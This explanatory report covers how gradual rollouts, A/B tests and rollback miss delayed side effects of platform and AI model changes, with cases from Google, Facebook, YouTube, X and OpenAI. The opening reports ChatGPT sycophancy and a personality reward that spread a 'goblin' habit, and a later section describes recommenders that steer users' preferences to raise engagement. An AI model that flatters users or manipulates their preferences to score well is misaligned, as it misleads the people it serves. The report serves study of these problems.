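After the April failure, OpenAI also planned to let users choose among several default personalities, since a single default could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. Personalisation may itself increase sycophancy. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. The questions and users were synthetic, but the result is a reason for developers to test for sycophancy both with and without personal information.

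A reward meant for one personality can also affect the others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began using goblins and other creatures in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI later traced the habit to a reward for a playful personality called "Nerdy". In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, this reward tended to score answers higher if they contained "goblin" or "gremlin".

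Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI believes the habit spread partly because the company reused answers from reinforcement learning as examples in later training.

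OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even without Nerdy. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress them.

The mentions of goblins were mostly harmless and easy to count with a word search. Flattery would be harder to trace this way, because a test has to check whether agreement was warranted before counting an answer as sycophantic.

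## Why can small changes with rollback miss late side effects?

Platforms and AI developers usually change a working system in small steps. They give a new version to a small random group, compare that group with other users in an A/B test, and launch the version if the results look good. If something goes wrong later, they can roll back to the earlier version. This routine catches many mistakes, but it is much worse at catching late side effects, which are unintended results that become visible only after the test has ended.

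### The case for gradual change

A small test limits harm. Suppose new weights would harm one user in a thousand on a platform with 100 million users. A test on 1% of users would harm about 1,000 people, while launching to everyone at once would harm 100,000. Changing one thing at a time also makes it easier to find the cause of a problem. Rollback can be fast too. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the previous version of GPT-4o.

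Some evidence also suggests that short tests usually lead to the same decisions as longer ones. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months. Most participants thought that changes rarely look good in a short test and turn out badly later, or the reverse. In 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) argues that a company gains more from running many short tests than it loses in reliability.

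But two months is a short time, and Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence on longer effects is scarce. Long experiments are expensive, so companies reserve them for major changes, and they tend to stop tests early when the first results are very bad. The workshop also identified types of change for which reversals are more common, including changes to content-quality signals, which designers adjust when they trade engagement against quality.

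A small change to a system can also have a large effect, as when true reward dropped suddenly in Pan and colleagues' simulations.

### Effects that outlast the test

In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang of Google's search advertising team describe how people become less likely to click on ads after seeing poor ones (ads blindness) and more likely to click after seeing good ones (ads sightedness). Both effects take time to develop, so a short test mainly measures the immediate effect of showing different ads.

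Suppose that showing more ads immediately raises total ad clicks by 10%, but users gradually become 12% less likely to click on any ad. If half of this learning takes place every four weeks, the results look like this:

| Time since the change | Fall in willingness to click | Total ad clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | +10.0% |
| 2 weeks | 3.5% | +6.1% |
| 12 weeks | 10.5% | −1.6% |
| Eventually | 12.0% | −3.2% |

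A two-week test would recommend a change that eventually reduces clicks.

Running a longer test does not solve the problem alone. The learned effect is usually much smaller than the immediate effect, and the immediate effect varies with the season and with other updates to the system. Hohnhold and colleagues found it practically impossible to correct for this variation with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment's design.

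Their simpler design adds a period at the end in which both groups see the same ads. Any remaining difference in behaviour must come from what the groups saw earlier. But the design gives no results until the main test ends, often several months later.

The other design gives results during the test. Google uses cookies, small files that identify browsers, to keep one fixed group of browsers on the new ads throughout the study. Each day, it also picks a fresh random group from browsers that nearly always get the old ads, and shows it the new ads for that day only. Both groups see the same kind of ads that day, but only the fixed group has long experience of them, so the difference in their clicks measures learning.

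Hohnhold and colleagues applied this design to ten changes in the number and ranking of ads. In each case, users' willingness to click approached a new level along a roughly exponential curve. Whether it rose or fell depended on the quality of the ads users had seen or clicked. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the conference paper on the same research, measures quality by an ad's relevance and the quality of the page it leads to.

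Google used these results to build a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measurements. In 2011 it also changed the formula for ranking ads to give more weight to users' satisfaction after clicking. On smartphones, it cut the number of ads by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. They give no revenue figures in their summary, but their evidence for learning is strong because they used random assignment and found that learning was consistently related to ad quality across many changes.

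Users also react slowly to advertising outside search. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners of the music service Pandora to nine levels of advertising and kept them at those levels for 21 months. According to Sigerson and colleagues, effects after a year could be more than double those after two months.

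Sigerson and colleagues also collected cases in which the direction of an effect changed:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook ranked posts for a random group with fewer quality terms | After 1 month, about 0.4% more posts viewed | After 2 years, less activity overall |
| YouTube lowered the scores of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | After 3 weeks, 0.5% less watch time | After 3 months, more watch time than in a comparison group |
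| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | At first, less time spent | After a year, more time spent |

After a month, Facebook's test would have supported removing the quality terms. YouTube's result shows that rolling back too early can also be a mistake, since a team that reacted to the numbers after three weeks would have abandoned an improvement.

Besides understating a growing cost, a short test can overstate a benefit that fades. At Pinterest, notification badges first raised the number of daily users by 7%, but the gain later fell to 2.5%. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a Microsoft experiment with about 600,000 users in which a page announcing new features changed behaviour in the first week but had no detectable effect by the end of the third week.

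### Small losses that add up

Even an immediate loss can escape detection if it is small. Suppose half of a platform's users return each week, and the company tests every change on two groups of 100,000 people. The standard error of the difference between the groups, which measures how much it varies by chance, is

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 100,000) ≈ 0.0022, or 0.22 percentage points

By the usual standard, a test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. That requires an effect of about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.6 points. A change that lowers the share of users who return by 0.2 points will produce a statistically significant loss in only about one test in seven. If twelve such changes pass their tests and their effects add up, the share falls by 2.4 points, from 50% to 47.6%.

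The company could reliably detect a loss of 0.2 points with about 980,000 users in each group. Large platforms have that many users, but they also need users for thousands of other tests.

Small gains could offset small losses. If each change were equally likely to add or remove 0.2 points, twelve changes would typically move the total by only about 0.7 points in either direction. The danger is greater when a company repeatedly launches changes for the same reason, such as higher engagement, and they all have the same side effect. For instance, X adjusted its weights in several small releases, and OpenAI's April 2025 update combined changes that had each looked beneficial.

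Delayed effects make the accumulated loss worse. Workshop participants told Sigerson and colleagues that, on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily use takes around a month to reach half its final size. If the effect grows along an exponential curve, a two-week test captures about 28% of it. A measured loss of 0.2 points would then grow to about 0.7, and the twelve changes would eventually cost 8.7 points instead of 2.4. Real effects will not follow this curve exactly, but a loss too small to detect in the test can still become important.

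### Reactions that affect both groups

An A/B test assumes that treating one group does not affect the other. Creators often violate this assumption because they make the same posts for both groups.

Suppose a higher weight on replies gives provocative posts 20% more views from users whose feeds have the new weight. But writing such posts loses a creator the equivalent of 5% of views, for example because some followers leave. In a test on 1% of users, provocation adds only 0.2% to the creator's total views, so creators have no reason to change. After a full launch it adds 20%, which outweighs the loss, so they have reason to write more provocative posts.

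A larger test doesn't necessarily help. If half of all users are in the test, provocation adds 10% to a creator's views, which is enough to make it worthwhile. But users in the control group, who still have the old weights, follow the same creators and see the same provocative posts, so comparing the two groups misses much of the harm. Facebook's 2018 ranking change had its effect through this kind of reaction from those who post, according to the publishers and political parties that complained about it. Hohnhold and colleagues likewise warn that tests on users cannot measure how advertisers and publishers respond.

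Friendships between users in the test and control groups can also make a side effect look smaller than it is. If new weights lead people in the test group to write fewer comments, their friends in the control group receive fewer comments and may post less themselves. The difference between the groups then shrinks, even though activity has fallen in both.

The prediction models also connect the two groups, though less visibly, because they usually learn from both groups' behaviour. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) gives the example of a new algorithm that promotes recent content. Its users produce more data about recent content, and the old algorithm also learns from that data. Researchers call the resulting error "symbiosis bias".

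*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) simulates this problem for a small change in a ranking weight. The simulated platform ranks videos by their predicted viewing time plus a weight times the predicted chance that the user will finish them. The test lowers this weight from 10 to 9, which favours long videos. Each simulated test split 1.28 million users equally between the two weights, and Si compared the results with what would happen if all users had one weight or the other.

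| Data used to train the models | Average error in the estimated effect on short videos' share | False alarms when both groups had the same weight |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups' data together | +1.8 percentage points | 4% |
| Each group's data separately | −0.3 points | 94% |
| Both groups' data, reweighted for each group | +0.2 points | 45% |

With shared data, the standard error was only about 0.1 points, so a company would have been confident in a badly biased estimate. Adding more users would have increased that confidence without removing the bias.

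Separate training reduced the bias, but each model learned from less data, and chance differences between the models affected everyone in a group. Standard statistics don't account for this source of error, which explains the false alarms. When only 20% of users were in the test group, separate training also had an average error of −1.9 points, about as large as the error with shared data.

Si's own method trains another model to estimate which group each record came from, and gives more weight to records typical of the group in question. It had little bias in both settings, but still gave far too many false alarms for this measure. The simulation used simple models and artificial users, so errors on a real platform could be quite different in size.

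### Harm that triggers no alarm

Staff will roll back a change only if they see some sign of harm. A longer test won't show one if the company never measures what the change harms. Similarly, a designer who watches only an incomplete proxy cannot tell when to update it.

Changes in users' preferences are a difficult example. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that engagement metrics assign no value to such changes. A recommender could replace all of a user's preferences and still score well if the user stayed engaged. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content is available for them. A system that plans for long-term engagement can therefore score higher by moving users towards the easier ones, so switching from clicks to a long-term engagement metric could make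 the problem worse.

Carroll and colleagues propose looking for these shifts before launch. They train a model on past interactions to predict how users' preferences would change under a new recommender. They then compare the predicted changes with ones they consider safe, such as those that would occur if the recommendations were random.

In simulations by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement drove different users towards the same preferences. A recommender that considered only the next choice did so less. On their safety measure, the long-term system scored 35% worse than the short-term one, which scored 40% worse than a system with a penalty for unsafe shifts. The simulated users followed an assumed pattern of preference change, and the researchers say that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence occurs in practice.

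Measuring how users' preferences change would not settle which changes are harmful. Someone who learns to enjoy jazz through recommendations may be grateful, while someone who develops an appetite for political insults may regret it later or never object. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences, such as earlier or later ones, an AI system should serve when it can influence them. All eight either permit undesirable influence or are too cautious.

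### Why old weights may not bring back the old system

Rollback restores a file of weights or a model. It does not directly restore the people who have adapted to the change.

Research on performative prediction offers a way to reason about this. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term for predictions that influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. If a platform predicts that someone will like a video and shows it prominently, that person becomes more likely to watch it.

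Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, separate two ways in which a new model can improve its results. Let φ be the current model, θ the new one, and D(θ) the data that users produce once θ is in use. The new model's error after launch is

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the new model's error on people as they behave now, and reducing it is *learning*. The bracketed term is the change in error that results from people changing their behaviour, and reducing it is *steering*. A short test on a few users mainly measures the first term, because most behaviour still reflects the old model.

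Repeated small updates can greatly change what people want. Suppose users want 20% of their feed to be sensational when they see no sensational posts, and each extra percentage point they see raises the share they want by half a point. The platform keeps adjusting the feed to match what users currently want. The sensational share rises from 0% to 20%, then 30%, 35% and 37.5%, and approaches 40%. Each update fits the latest data better than the previous feed did, but together the updates nearly double the share of sensational posts that users want.

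At 40% the process reaches a *performatively stable* point, where retraining the model on the data it produces leaves it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to such a point if people's behaviour responds weakly enough to the model and the error function meets certain conditions. In the example, each update halves the remaining distance. But a stable model may not be the best available. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where what we hear does not challenge our beliefs.

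In the basic theory, rollback would still work perfectly because the data depend only on the model now in use. Restoring the old feed would immediately restore the old appetite of 20%. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) lets behaviour depend on earlier models as well, and notes that different groups adapt at different speeds. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) allows behaviour to depend on the full history in any way.

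Suppose 10% of creators write provocative posts under the old weights, and 50% would eventually do so under the new ones. Each week, the gap between the actual share and the long-run share under the current weights shrinks by a tenth. The company rolls back to the old weights after 12 weeks.

| Week | Weights in use since the previous row | Provocative creators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Old | 10% |
| 2 | New | 18% |
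| 12 | New | 39% |
| 16 | Old | 29% |
| 24 | Old | 18% |

Twelve weeks after rollback, more than a quarter of the excess remains. If creators abandon the habit more slowly than they learned it, closing only 2% of the gap each week, 33% of them would still be provocative in week 24. In either case, rollback would not bring back users who had left the platform in the meantime.

In their experiment on X, Gauthier and colleagues also examined what the chronological feed would contain for people who had switched to the algorithm and followed new accounts. Posts from conservative accounts were 9 percentage points (60%) more common than in the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 15.5 points). Switching back would therefore not have restored the old selection of posts. The size of the difference is uncertain because the estimate comes from the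 minority of participants who let a browser extension record their feeds, but there was no such difference before the experiment.

Later models can also preserve the effects of a withdrawn version. A recommender that goes back to its old weights may still use a prediction model trained on behaviour under the new weights. Restoring the old prediction model as well avoids this, but that model was not trained on data about recent posts or users. OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins after the company removed the reward that had encouraged it, because a later model had already started training.

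### Long holdouts

A *holdout* is a group of users whom a company keeps on an old version for a long time while everyone else receives successive changes. It helps detect both effects that appear late and small effects that add up. In the example of the twelve changes, the company could compare 10,000 users on the old version with a much larger number on the current one. That comparison would reliably detect a total loss as small as about 1.4 points, so it would reveal the 2.4-point loss that the twelve separate tests were likely to miss.

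Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that Facebook runs thousands of A/B tests a day and keeps a holdout group to measure their joint effect over a longer period. He and his colleagues used this group to study how online ads affect users' welfare. An existing holdout can help researchers study harm that nobody thought to measure at first, because they can later survey users inside and outside it, but they still have to suspect the harm and ask the right question.

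A holdout shows that something is wrong but not which change caused it. The company could test removing six of the twelve changes together, which would restore 1.2 points, and then test three of those six. Three changes account for 0.6 points, which a test with 100,000 users per group can just detect. Finding the effect of a single change would again require almost a million users per group. The search also becomes harder if the changes affect one another.

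However, the new weights still affect holdout users, who see posts by creators who have adapted to them and may get predictions from models trained on everyone's behaviour. Comparing the two groups can therefore miss even a large harm if it reaches both equally. Holdouts also have drawbacks for their members. Facebook's long test of quality terms exposed a random group to more clickbait for two years, and a company could hardly justify withholding an important safety fix in the same way.

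### Predicting late effects from early ones

Companies that cannot wait for a holdout may use a *surrogate index*, which predicts a long-term outcome from several short-term ones. Suppose that, in past data, users with one more active day in their first week were 4 percentage points more likely to be active six months later. If new weights raise activity by 0.1 days a week, the index predicts a long-term gain of 0.4 points. A real index would combine many such measures.

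*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the standard version:

- Nothing except the treatment makes the test and control groups systematically different, which random assignment ensures.
- The treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term measures in the index.
- Given those measures and users' background characteristics, the long-term outcome is related to them in the same way in the past data and in the experiment.

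Early activity is often a doubtful guide to later activity. People with more free time may use a platform more both now and in six months, so activity in the first week can predict later activity without causing it. Workshop participants also described how teams can game an early metric. If activity after 7 days has predicted activity after 60, a team can send notifications every 7 days to raise the early number, and the old relationship no longer holds. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the worst case, called the surrogate paradox, in which short-term engagement rises while long-term retention falls.

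Methods for predicting long-term effects have a mixed record. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from a surrogate index after one month were indistinguishable from estimates based on 18 months of actual revenue. In the Pandora experiment, several methods that relied on non-experimental data gave biased predictions of long-term effects, sometimes with the wrong sign. A surrogate index's confidence intervals can also be too narrow, because they do not account for the possibility that its assumptions are false.

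Sigerson and colleagues recommend learning the index from past experiments where possible. But this requires at least as many long experiments as the index has components, and few companies have run that many. Past notification tests may also be of little use for predicting the effects of a ranking change. Participants often found it hard to improve on the simplest substitute, the early effect on the same metric that matters in the long run. For quality signals, though, the early effect is sometimes misleading, as it was in Facebook's test.

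An index helps with delayed effects when a new change resembles earlier ones. It cannot account for creator reactions that are absent from the past data, and it predicts only the outcome the company chose.

### Tests on regions and creators

A company can capture reactions across a platform by randomly assigning weights to whole regions or groups of closely connected users. Most of a local publisher's audience then has the same weights, which gives the publisher a reason to adapt. Most friends are also in the same group.

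Testing by region is less precise. Suppose a company assigns 25 regions to each version, and return rates normally differ between regions with a standard deviation of 2 points. The test can reliably detect only effects of about 1.6 points or more, even with millions of users in every region. Comparing each region with its own past would make the test more sensitive, but it would probably still miss losses of 0.2 points. Creators with a national or global audience would also respond to an average of the two versions.

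Alternatively, the company can randomly split creators into two groups and apply the new weights only to one group's posts. This can show whether the incentive changes what creators produce. However, both groups compete for the same places in users' feeds, so some of the views one group gains are taken from the other. After a full launch, every creator would have the new incentive, and much of the first group's advantage would disappear.

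Some companies run experiments that switch an entire market back and forth between two versions. Si notes that effects can carry over from one period to the next. Switching is therefore a poor way to study habits that take months to form.

### Reverse experiments

After a launch, a company can put a random group of users back on the old version. This *reverse experiment* needs no preparation before the launch and tests how rollback would affect individual users.

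If switching users back produces no measurable effect, the change may have had no effect, or its effect may have persisted after the switch. On X, Gauthier and colleagues found political effects only when they switched the algorithm on, so a company that had only tested switching it off could have concluded that the algorithm had no political influence. To tell the two explanations apart, a company needs to set aside a comparable group before launch that never uses the new version.

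Reverse experiments also leave out people who stopped using the platform because of the change, since these experiments randomly sample current users.

### Stopping rules set in advance

A company can decide before a test which results will block or reverse a launch. This makes it harder for managers to dismiss an inconvenient result, but how well it works depends on the details of the rule.

A common rule blocks a change if the test finds a statistically significant loss. As the calculation above shows, this rule lets most losses of 0.2 points through. Under a stricter rule, the company would launch a change only if the whole 95% confidence interval were above −0.2, to show that a loss of 0.2 points is unlikely. Only about one harmless change in seven would pass with 100,000 users in each group, compared with about four in five with 980,000. The company would therefore have to run larger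 tests or launch fewer changes.

A limit on each change also needs a limit on the total. If each change may lower a metric by up to 0.3 points, twelve changes that each lower it by 0.2 all comply, even though together they lower it by 2.4. A rule that the current version may not fall more than 1 point below a holdout would block the sixth change. The rule works only if the company doesn't replace the holdout's version with a newer one whenever the limit approaches, since losses can then start accumulating again.

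The rule also needs a time limit that suits the expected effect. YouTube's change to tabloid-style videos would have failed a rule based on watch time at three weeks. Immediate danger to users justifies a quick rollback, but a small fall in engagement after a quality improvement may be a reason to wait. If a change could alter creators' habits or drive users away for good, the decision before launch matters more, because a stopping rule can end the change without undoing those effects.
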